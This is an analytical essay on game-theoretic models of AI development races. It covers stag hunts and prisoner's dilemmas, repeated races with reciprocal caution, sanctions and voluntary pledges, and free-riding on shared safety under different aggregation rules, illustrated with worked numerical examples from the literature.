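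The formula correctly identifies the type of game, but the payoff from losing still affects how much each side must trust the other. Suppose doom has a 20% probability and is nine times as bad as winning is good. In the essay's model, pausing is then worthwhile if the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the game is still a stag hunt, but the required confidence rises to about 62%. If the probability of doom is exactly at the 10% threshold, a country would have to be certain that its rival will pause. Ash's worry about losing is therefore a reason to want good verification, even if it does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

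Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about states and call the race a "trust dilemma." They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower rival militaries should also expect a race for it to risk war and loss of control. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if its rival is at least about 11% likely to do so, which supports their claim that verification need not be perfect. A wider gap between the good and bad equilibria does not always lower the required confidence, though they say it does. In the reciprocity case above, the gap is 20 points and the required confidence is still 80%, because a developer gains little by matching a rival's caution and loses a lot if the rival is not in fact cautious.

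Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind: 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Against a rival that holds back, racing and holding back then yield the same payoff. Racing is still better against a rival that races, so these payoffs alone give a cautious state little reason to hold back. Their case for restraint therefore depends largely on their further argument that a state's restraint makes its opponent substantially less likely to race.

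*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the AI race is a "permanent" prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing gradually and visibly depletes the fish that tempted people to overfish, so cooperation becomes more attractive over time. AI capability does not run out, the race may be decided once, and a rival's safety culture is mostly invisible. The post concedes, however, that the game moves toward a stag hunt if racers come to doubt that they can control what they build. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

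Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest formal argument that fear of disaster will not stop the race. A disaster causes both players the same loss whoever deploys first, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying first with coming second. Suppose deployment costs 10, is safe half the time, and gives the whole prize to whoever deploys first. Deploying first is better than coming second if the prize is above 20, whether the loss from a disaster is 100 or 1,000. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 120 for the smaller loss or 1,020 for the larger. Tan calls the range between 20 and the higher threshold the "suicide region," where players deploy although they expect to lose. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument about Washington and Beijing without the mathematics.

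Tan's cancellation depends on the rival deploying, at the same risk, if the player does not. Tan acknowledges this in his response to the RAND model, which he takes to describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his own model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. Supporters of the stag hunt would agree that racing is the best response to a rival that is certain to race. They disagree with Tan about whether a rival would stop if it saw the other side stop, and his model cannot settle that because it assumes the rival would continue.

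Another part of Tan's model suggests that visible caution could help even in a race already under way. A player that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the loss from a disaster times the difference in their chances of success. If a disaster causes a loss of 100 and the player puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the extra incentive is 10. The rival could remove this incentive by showing that it was equally careful.

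Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, however much the participants behave as if they were racing. A commenter objected that if a rival builds an aligned AI first, the losing developer is still at the winner's mercy. Both points can hold, because losing can be harmful in a stag hunt as long as racing while the other developer holds back is worse than mutual restraint.

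Some races may not be dilemmas. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each, a structure called Deadlock. But a private risk of a setback builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each overall, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, so mutual safety is better only if the risk of a setback is above about 13%.

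The leader and the laggard can also respond differently. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) model two states that each pause or race, where a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe. They express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Under their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, two equally capable states are in a stag hunt if that harm is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below this range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does. If one state leads the other by 0.2 in capability and the harm is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, and it is exploitation as defined here.

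The models therefore agree with each other more than the slogans do. In most of them, the game depends on how likely and how bad a disaster is compared with the value of winning, and people disagree widely about both. This is also true in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where, of the two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high.

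Chicken gets much less attention, partly because of how these models treat risk. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic, but their model assumes that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second country's acceleration added to the danger. In the example with a gain of 18 and a cost of 10, suppose the second country's acceleration raised the cost to 40. Each country would then want to accelerate only if the other did not, and the prisoner's dilemma would become chicken.

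## Reciprocal caution in repeated races

In the exploitation case, being Unsafe against a Safe rival pays 72, mutual safety pays 45 each, mutual carelessness 32 each, and being Safe against an Unsafe rival 3. Suppose these are the payoffs for one round, perhaps one generation of products. Each developer sees what the other did last time, and after every round there is a probability δ that the same two play again. (A disaster now destroys only that round's prize, so the example leaves out disasters that end the race for everybody.)

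### How a threat can keep both developers safe

Each developer could choose Safe until it sees the other choose Unsafe, and then choose Unsafe in every later round. A cheater gains 27 in the round when it cheats (72 rather than 45) and loses 13 in every later round (32 rather than 45). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore brings no expected net gain if 13δ/(1 − δ) is at least 27, so δ must be at least 27/40, or 0.675. At that probability, the developers expect about two more rounds.

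The threat is believable because Unsafe is already the best response to an Unsafe rival. A milder rule, starting Safe and then copying the rival's last move, deters cheating at the same probability. A cheater that returned to Safe after one round would gain 27 and then lose 42 while its rival retaliated, so a δ of only 0.64 is enough to deter this.

A detection lag weakens the threat. If the rival notices one round late, the cheater gets 72 twice before its payoff falls to 32. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.675, so δ must be at least 0.82, or at least 0.88 with a lag of two rounds.

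Observing each other's conduct makes it possible for developers to sustain mutual safety in a repeated race, but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to choose Unsafe in every round, both will choose Unsafe, no matter how likely another round is.

The possibility of a decisive win that ends the race lowers δ, because a cheater can't be punished in rounds that never take place. Suppose the developers would otherwise meet again with probability 0.9, but in each round there is a 25% chance that one of them wins outright. The probability of another round is then 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is equal to the threshold, and any larger chance of a decisive win would make the threat of punishment too weak. If cutting corners also makes the cheater more likely to win, cheating itself helps the cheater escape punishment. If both developers know which round is the last, neither has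 a reason to be Safe in it, so cheating in the round before can't be punished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### A race with a finish line

*To regulate or not*, a 2019 preprint by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, combines repeated rounds with a decisive win. Two developers race to complete W steps. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they share if they finish together. They also divide a smaller market income, b, in every round.

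| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the main examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W | Steps needed to finish | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market income per round, divided in proportion to speed | 4 |
| c | Cost of being Safe for one round | 1 |
| s | Steps per round when Unsafe (a Safe developer takes 1) | 1.5 |
| p | Probability of a setback for a developer that is always Unsafe | Varies |
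| f | Probability that a developer's carelessness in a round comes to light | Varies |

A careless developer that suffers a setback loses everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer was Unsafe, so a developer that is Unsafe half the time faces half the risk of one that is always Unsafe. When a developer's carelessness is discovered, customers avoid its product and it earns nothing from the market in that round, while a Safe rival takes the whole market benefit, b.

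Developers in the model follow one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe do not depend on what the rival does. Under Conditionally Safe, the reciprocal strategy, a developer starts Safe and then copies the rival's previous move.

The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation and developers don't work out a best response. A population of 100 virtual developers play one another in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns. At the imitation strength in the main examples, a developer that compares itself with one earning 10 more per round copies it about 73% of the time. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The model predicts the share of time that the population spends on each strategy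 in the long run.

Risk dominance is a quicker way to make that prediction. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more on average against opponents who are evenly split between the two. In a large population where everyone uses one of the strategies, a single newcomer using the other is more likely to take over if the newcomer's strategy is the risk-dominant one. Unsafe is risk-dominant in the earlier stag hunt, because a developer had to be 80% sure that its rival would choose Safe before choosing Safe itself.

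### Short races

In a short race the prize is worth far more than the market income. With the values above and a setback probability of 0.6, the prize yields these average payoffs per round:

| Strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two Safe developers share a prize of 10,000 after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, or 150 per round, but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it averages 60 per round. Two Unsafe developers share the prize, so each averages half that, or 30 per round.

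Mutual safety pays more than mutual carelessness when B/(2W) > (1 − p)sB/(2W), or p > 1 − 1/s. Always Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when B/(2W) > (1 − p) × 3sB/(2W), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). When s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If p is below 0.33, developers earn more by being careless, and carelessness spreads. If p is above 0.78, they earn more by being careful, and safety spreads. Han and his coauthors call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where mutual safety would pay more but carelessness spreads.

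The payoffs in the table form a prisoner's dilemma. If p rises above two-thirds, an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one gets less than 50, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The dilemma zone therefore contains both games.

The lower threshold depends on measuring payoffs per round, which rewards a pair of developers for finishing sooner. If total payoffs were used instead, two careless developers would share the same prize as two careful ones but sometimes lose it, so mutual safety would have the higher payoff at any real risk of a setback. The claim that carelessness benefits both developers when the risk is below 0.33 therefore depends on how much an earlier prize is worth.

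The dilemma zone also grows with the number of developers, because a single careless developer can keep all the careful ones from winning the prize. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33.

### Why copying the rival does not help in a short race

Adding the Conditionally Safe strategy does not change either threshold. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) contrast this with ordinary repeated dilemmas, where such a strategy usually promotes cooperation.

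A Conditionally Safe developer loses the race to an Always Unsafe rival because of the first round, when it takes one step and the rival takes 1.5. It then copies the rival and moves just as fast, but it never makes up the half step. When the rival completes its 100 steps, the Conditionally Safe developer has completed 99.5 and gets none of the prize. Its retaliation reduces only the rival's market income, which hardly matters in a short race.

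This result depends heavily on treating a half-step lead as decisive. If finishing half a step apart counted as a tie, an Always Unsafe developer would get 30 rather than 60 against a Conditionally Safe one. Conditionally Safe would then be risk-dominant whenever p was above 0.33, and the dilemma zone would disappear. So copying fails in the model when a rival can turn one unanswered round into a permanent lead, and the result may have little bearing on races where small leads are easily reversed.

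A later model, in the evolutionary part of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, addresses the slow start by adding a strategy that plays Unsafe first and then copies the other developer. With strong imitation, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe when the maximum setback risk is 10%, the new strategy when it is 60%, and Conditionally Safe when it is 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses these predictions as a benchmark for language models and describes them as a shift from unconditional speed to an aggressive opening and then to conditional restraint.

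Opening Unsafe keeps a developer from falling behind a careless rival. It also gives a lead over an Always Safe rival at little risk, because the developer copies that rival and plays Safe from the second round on. But two developers that both open this way will copy each other and stay Unsafe until the race ends. The change at 60% is therefore less encouraging than it seems, because a population of these copiers is just as careless as one that is Always Unsafe.

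### Long races with weak monitoring

In a race of a million steps, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and the developers get almost all their income from the market. Losing half a step no longer matters. If carelessness is never discovered (f = 0), and before allowing for setbacks, two Safe developers get 1 each per round and two Unsafe developers get 2 each. When a Safe developer faces an Unsafe one, the Safe developer gets 0.6 and the Unsafe one gets 2.4.

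Against an Always Unsafe rival, an Always Safe developer gets 0.6 in every round. A Conditionally Safe developer gets 0.6 in the first round and 2 in each later round, and it reduces the rival's income in those later rounds from 2.4 to 2. A Conditionally Safe developer is therefore much harder to exploit, and it does just as well as Always Safe against other careful developers.

The order changes as monitoring improves. Applying the formulas in *To regulate or not* to these values gives the setback probabilities above which each strategy is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe:

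| Probability that carelessness comes to light (f) | Always Safe | Conditionally Safe | Mutual safety pays more than mutual carelessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 (any risk is enough) | 0.17 | 0.33 |

When f is 0.5, customers punish the careless developer often enough that its rival does better by staying Safe. An Always Safe developer averages 1.8 per round against an Unsafe one. A Conditionally Safe developer copies its rival's carelessness, exposes itself to the same punishment and averages only 1.5. In this example, Always Safe overtakes Conditionally Safe once f reaches a little under 0.4.

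The formulas are biased toward Conditionally Safe because they omit the setback risk it runs when it copies an Unsafe rival, which it does in every round after the first. Including that risk would raise its threshold without monitoring from 0.25 to 0.50, which is still better than the 0.64 for Always Safe. At f = 0.3, however, its threshold would be 0.45, which is worse than the 0.34 for Always Safe. Conditional caution therefore has a clear advantage only when monitoring is very weak.

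Without monitoring, Conditionally Safe can also spread at setback probabilities between 0.25 and 0.50, where careless developers would earn more. Han and his coauthors conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in long races with these setback probabilities. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoffs, and people outside the race might prefer the caution.

### Sanctions and rewards

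If copying a rival's unsafe behavior would come too late to affect who wins, a developer could slow the rival down instead. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments* describes a punishing strategy in which a developer always plays Safe but, after seeing its rival play Unsafe, slows the rival down and loses some speed itself. The developer might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate.

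If the sanction takes at least 1.5 steps per round from both developers, the race stops, nobody collects the prize, and carelessness no longer brings an advantage. Punishment is then risk-dominant over Always Unsafe throughout the dilemma zone, from 0.33 upward. Even a very inefficient sanction can therefore work, whereas in ordinary dilemmas punishment generally has to do little harm to the punisher.

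When the risk is low, efficient sanctions lead to what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A developer that can slow its rival a lot while barely slowing itself will win races, so punishers spread even where pairs of careless developers would earn more.

Rewards avoid that problem. A rewarding developer gives up some speed to help a Safe rival go faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Always Safe developers accept this help without giving any, so they outperform the rewarders, but rewarders can first displace Always Unsafe. If a reward adds 3 steps per round to the rival's speed and slows the giver by 1.5, rewarding is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when the probability of a setback exceeds 0.44, compared with 0.78 for Always Safe. In most of the dilemma zone, however, punishment reduces carelessness at least as much as rewards do. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody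 knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is known to be high.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties

Sanctions can also apply only to developers that have promised to be careful. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers pledge before a short race to be Safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and it may cost a little to make. The model has five strategies, which here have descriptive names:

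| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge-keeper | Yes | Safe if both pledge, otherwise Unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | As above, and slows a rival that breaks its pledge |
| Cheat | Yes | Always Unsafe |
| Open racer | No | Always Unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always Safe |

Open racers dominate when the risk of a setback is low, so over-regulation does not occur. Enforcers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe developers dominate at higher risks.

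Pledges succeed where Conditionally Safe fails because each developer learns before the first step whether the other has pledged. An enforcer that sees an open racer refuse to pledge is Unsafe from the start, so it does not fall half a step behind. In the example with p = 0.6, the open racer then gets 30 per round, rather than the 60 it would get against a Safe developer. Two enforcers get 50 each. If the pledge costs almost nothing, enforcers are risk-dominant over open racers whenever p is above 0.33.

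Cheats are harder to deal with, because they make the pledge and then race against a careful rival. Suppose the penalty slows the cheat by 1 step per round and the enforcer by 0.3. The cheat drops from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, the enforcer drops from 1 to 0.7, and the enforcer wins. If the penalty instead slows the enforcer by a full step per round, the enforcer stops entirely and the cheat wins, though only after about 198 rounds rather than 67. Cheats appear in the simulations when punishment is this inefficient.

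An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with broadly similar results, but the size of the penalty still matters. A penalty of half a step per round only slows the cheat to the speed of its careful rival, so the cheat keeps the half-step lead it gained in the opening round. In the simulations, the smaller institutional penalty also reduces carelessness less than the larger one does in the dilemma zone.

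A pledge in the model binds a developer only if its rival is bound too, unlike the unilateral promises to pause that several AI companies have weakened or dropped. The model also assumes that somebody notices a broken pledge after one round and can slow the offender.

### Unequal and connected developers

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks, where each races against its neighbors and imitates them. A regular grid, in which every developer has four or eight neighbors, changes the results very little. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, make carelessness much less common in the dilemma zone of short races.

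A likely reason is that a hub adds up its payoffs from many races, so its neighbors tend to imitate it. In the example above, a Safe hub gets 50 from each neighbor that copies it, while an Unsafe hub gets only 30, so being copied undermines an Unsafe hub's success. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, the networks behaved much like the regular ones, which supports this explanation.

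Making a few hubs permanently Safe strengthens the effect. In long races, fixing just the largest hub (0.1% of the population) as Safe was usually enough to make everyone Safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks. The study includes only the strategies Always Safe and Always Unsafe, so the hubs spread caution by example rather than by threatening to retaliate. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect that conditional strategies would make little difference in short races and more in long ones.

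### Private risk, perfect observation and imitation

In all these models, a setback mostly harms the developer that suffers it, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI concerns shared risk. A supplement to *To regulate or not* lets an Unsafe developer's setback destroy some or all of its Safe rival's payoff too. In short races, this does not change the thresholds, because a Safe developer that has lost the prize has almost no payoff left to destroy. In long races, sharing the damage makes unsafe development more common. Without monitoring, the threshold for Conditionally Safe rises from 0.25 to 0.50 when the damage is fully shared, because the harm to careful developers makes others less likely to copy their strategy.

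Even this version omits much of what shared risk usually means. An Unsafe developer faces the same probability of a setback whether its rival is Safe or Unsafe, so the rival's caution never makes carelessness less dangerous for that developer. Developers therefore cannot free-ride on a rival's caution, and the model cannot be evidence that visible caution would lead rivals to reciprocate rather than free-ride.

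The models also assume that Conditionally Safe developers always see the rival's last move correctly. The monitoring probability, f, is only the chance that customers discover carelessness. Under "weak monitoring", the public therefore rarely learns of carelessness, while the rival always does. This is an odd combination, because AI companies can see little of one another's precautions.

Errors can do lasting damage when developers copy each other's moves. If one of two Conditionally Safe developers mistakes a Safe move for an Unsafe one, it retaliates, the other copies the retaliation, and they take turns being Unsafe. With the payoffs at the start of this section, they then average 37.5 per round rather than 45. A second mistake can make both Unsafe at once. In a long enough race with occasional random errors of this kind, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average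 38, however rare the errors are. A developer that sometimes forgave an apparent Unsafe move would limit the damage, but none of the strategies above does this.

These models also treat observation as free. *Trust or Check?* (2026) makes it costly in a repeated game between AI developers and users, who can either pay to check a developer's conduct or trust it. The desirable outcome arises when penalties for unsafe behavior exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally. Rivals differ from users, but they would also have to pay for inspections or audits, and they might be tempted to stop checking after a long run of good conduct.

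Imitation is plausible when many developers run many races and can see which approaches succeed. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, published in The Conversation, describes "hundreds" of AI races with different objectives, from digital marketing to military hardware. Imitation is a less natural description of a few large firms that may compete only once to build the most powerful systems, because they have no finished races to copy from and can plan ahead.

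A developer that plans ahead could cut corners only at the very end, which Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe all rule out. Suppose both developers in a 100-step race are Safe for 99 rounds and one is Unsafe in the last. Under the rule that a half-step lead is decisive, the Unsafe developer wins the whole prize. Even if being Unsafe in every round would carry a 90% risk of a setback, being Unsafe in one round of 100 carries a risk of only 0.9%. Its expected prize is then about 9,910, rather than the 5,000 it would expect from staying Safe. Risks above the upper threshold of 0.78, where safety spreads by imitation, would therefore not deter it. If there were another round and the Unsafe developer went back to being Safe, a Conditionally Safe rival could recover the half step, so this strategy is much less attractive when nobody knows which round will be the last.

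## Free-riding on a shared reduction in risk

Free-riding cannot occur in the repeated-race models. When developers share the risk, however, a rival's caution may give a developer less reason to be cautious itself. Whether it does depends on how the developers' safety levels combine into one risk.

### How separate safety levels combine

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared several such rules for public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies them to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defenses. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' total effort (the sum) or on its lowest point (the weakest link). If a city has several walls, its safety may depend only on the highest (the best effort). The Armstrong model adds another rule, in which only the winner's safety level counts.

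Suppose developers A and B each get 100 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. Their safety levels combine into a joint level F, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − (1 − F)², so the first precautions help most. Full safety would cost A 80 and B 120, and lower levels cost proportionately less. Safety levels do not affect who wins. If A were the only developer, it would choose 0.6, the level at which the cost of a little more safety equals the benefit. If B were the only developer, it would choose 0.4.

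The table gives A's best response to each safety level it might see B choose. It also includes another rule, independent failures, in which each developer may cause a disaster by itself.

| How the levels combine | B at 0 | B at 0.1 | B at 0.3 | B at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Best effort | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner's level alone (even chance of winning) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
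| Independent failures | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When risk depends on the sum of the developers' safety levels, developer A wants a total of 0.6 and supplies whatever is missing. The more safety it observes from others, the less it provides itself, by the same amount.

Under best effort, A's safety level drops suddenly from 0.6 to 0 once B reaches 0.2. To improve on B's level, A has to provide the whole 0.6 itself, which leaves it with 84 − 48 = 36. If B is at 0.3, A gets 51 by doing nothing. A little visible caution from B can therefore make everyone less safe. When B goes from 0 to 0.3, the risk of disaster rises from 16% to 49%.

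If risk depends only on the winner's safety level, A's precautions matter only when A wins. B's safety level does not change the benefit of those precautions, so A has nothing to free-ride on. In a real race, B's caution would also affect A's chance of winning, which is how the laggard overtakes the leader in the Armstrong model.

The last two rules make safety levels complements. Under the weakest link, A matches B up to 0.6, since being more careful than B achieves nothing. With independent failures, A's effort is more likely to be wasted if B is careless.

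The earlier Safe/Unsafe examples fit this pattern. The free-riding case, where nearly all the risk comes from the second careless developer, is close to best effort. The exploitation case has a 20% risk with one careless developer and 36% with two, which is what two independent 20% risks produce. The reciprocity case has a 40% risk with one careless developer and 50% with two, which is closer to the weakest link.

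Different precautions probably affect the shared risk in different ways. If one developer publishes a safety technique that everyone can copy, the risk may depend on the best effort by any developer. If a thief could cause a disaster with any developer's model, the risk of theft depends mostly on the developer with the weakest security. A developer could then sensibly do less safety research after seeing a rival do more, but the rival's better security would be no reason to neglect its own.

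Adding a third developer that would choose 0.2 on its own leaves the total at 0.6 under the sum but lowers the weakest link from 0.4 to 0.2. Varian shows that as more developers with varying costs join, systems become more reliable under the sum and less reliable under the weakest link.

### Varian's result on observed contributions

In 1994 Varian showed that when contributions to a public good add up, letting one contributor see the other's choice before choosing can lower the total but never raise it, compared with simultaneous choices.

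If A and B choose at the same time under the sum rule, A does 0.6 and B does nothing. No other pair is an equilibrium, because A would raise any smaller total to 0.6. The risk of disaster is 16%.

Now A chooses first, and B sees A's choice before making its own. If A does nothing, B brings the total to 0.4, and A gets 64. If A does 0.6, it gets only 36. A therefore does nothing. The total falls to 0.4, the risk rises to 36%, and B's payoff drops from 84 to 16.

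The follower raises the total to the level it would choose if it were the only contributor (its solo level), and adds nothing if the first mover has already reached that level. The total is therefore the larger of the first mover's contribution and the follower's solo level. The first mover never gains by contributing more than its own solo level, so the total cannot exceed the larger of the two solo levels, which is the total when both move simultaneously.

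The harm here comes from a first mover that does little because it knows the follower will see this and make up some of the difference, not from a follower that relaxes after seeing caution. If B moves first, it does nothing and A does 0.6, as in simultaneous play. Varian therefore recommends that the party with less to gain from safety, relative to its cost, move first. If B's solo level were below 0.2, A would provide the safety itself even as first mover, because B would do too little for A to free-ride on.

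In the earlier game of chicken, observation reduced the risk from about 3.7% to 2% because developers who couldn't observe each other randomized, and sometimes both chose Unsafe by chance. Under Varian's sum rule, simultaneous play has only one equilibrium total, so there are no such accidents for observation to prevent.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI developers poorly. One is that the first mover cannot add to its contribution later. If A could, B would also do nothing and wait, knowing that A would rather contribute 0.6 than leave the system unprotected. To free-ride this way, a developer has to make its carelessness hard to reverse, for example by dissolving a safety team that would take years to rebuild.

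The effect of observation also depends on the rule for combining safety levels. Observation helps under the weakest-link rule, where only the lower level counts. If the developers choose in secret, there are many equilibria, from both at 0 to both at 0.4. With observation, the first mover knows that the follower will match it up to 0.4, so it chooses 0.4 and the worse equilibria disappear.

Varian treats best effort as equivalent to the sum, but the two differ in the example above. When choices are secret, there is a second equilibrium in which B does 0.4 and A does nothing, because A would have to do the whole 0.6 itself to improve on it. If the developers were in that equilibrium, having B move first, where A can see its choice, would raise the level to 0.6.

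The first mover must also know what the follower will do. Suppose A thinks B's solo level is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0. Doing nothing is then worth only 32 to A, while choosing 0.6 is worth 36, the most A can get, so A provides the full 0.6 itself. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) finds that when contributors are uncertain how much the others value the public good, the expected total contribution can even be higher when they move sequentially than when they move simultaneously.

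Finally, the followers in Varian's model care only about their own payoffs. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested the model with pairs of people. In one version of the game, total contributions were lower when players moved sequentially, as predicted, but first movers did not gain the predicted advantage. The working paper of the same title attributes this to followers who sometimes punished a low first contribution by giving less than would have maximized their own payoff. First movers therefore gave more than they otherwise would have. A developer that tried to leave safety to its rival might be punished in the same way, though a company answerable to investors may be less willing to lose money to punish a rival.

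### When the loser can also cause the disaster

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the Armstrong model to a race between two states in which the loser's precautions also matter, because both sides may run risky tests. The probability of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with a weight of γ, between 0.5 and 1, on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, whether each state knows both states' capabilities, only its own, or neither.

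The formula is simplest when states know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Unless full safety is already worthwhile, each state's safety level is 1 − e(1 − γ) times what it would be if only the winner's safety counted, where e is enmity and γ is the weight on the winner's safety. With e = 0.9 and equal weights, the multiplier is 0.55. A state that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 chooses 0.44, and the risk rises from 20% to 56%.

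If only the winner's safety level affects the risk, a state benefits from its own caution only when it wins, and it then gets the full value of success. If the loser's safety level also affects the risk, part of the benefit comes when the rival wins, and the rival's success is worth only 1 − e to the state. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect.

Losers may also be less careful than winners. In the earlier Armstrong example, the leader won with a safety level of 0.4, while the laggard's level was 0.2. Giving the two levels equal weight would lower the average to 0.3 and raise the risk from 60% to 70%, even if neither developer changed its behavior.

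The two weights always add up to 1, so the model moves danger from the winner to the loser without adding a second source of it. The model is a version of the sum rule, and the result might not hold if the two developers' failures were independent.

The states also choose their safety levels without seeing each other's, so the result is about incentives to neglect safety and not about responses to visible caution. But the payoffs suggest what a state might do if it could see. Take a state with a safety level of 0.5 and enmity of 0.9, and compare what it gains by winning rather than losing:

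| Rival's safety level | Only the winner's level counts | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

If only the winner counts, a careful rival makes losing less bad and weakens the motive to race. With equal weights, the rival's caution also makes the state's own victory safer, so winning becomes more attractive. The state might then cut its precautions in order to win with a technology that its rival had helped to make safe, which would combine free-riding with exploitation. (A careful rival is also slower, so the chances of winning would change too.)

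### Visible safety along a supply chain

Some models of AI supply chains let one company build directly on another's visible safety work. These companies are business partners rather than rivals, but they have incentives similar to those of racing developers to leave safety to each other.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. The generalist sets a safety level, on a scale that can go above 1, and the specialist sees it and can add to it. Each pays the square of the amount it adds, and they share revenue equal to the final safety level.

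If the generalist and the specialist share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to safety and earns about 0.19. The specialist would add 0.25 whatever safety level it saw the generalist choose, because revenue rises at a constant rate with safety and the specialist's cost depends only on its own addition. Seeing the generalist's safety level therefore doesn't lead the specialist to free-ride.

Free-riding starts when a regulator requires the specialist's final product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reaches. The generalist can then contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 to sell the product. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in the same way, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower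 it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety however the two companies share the revenue, provided neither takes all of it.

The generalist is like Varian's first mover, except that a law guarantees the specialist's contribution. Regulating both companies removes the temptation to free-ride. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the final product, each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation, and safety doubles. The companies would not have reached this outcome without regulation, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.75 once the generalist had contributed its share.

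*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms. The firms bear the costs of safety failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and can train the provider's model further to reduce them. Here the firms do free-ride, because each has a target for total safety training and reduces its own training by whatever the provider's work is worth to it.

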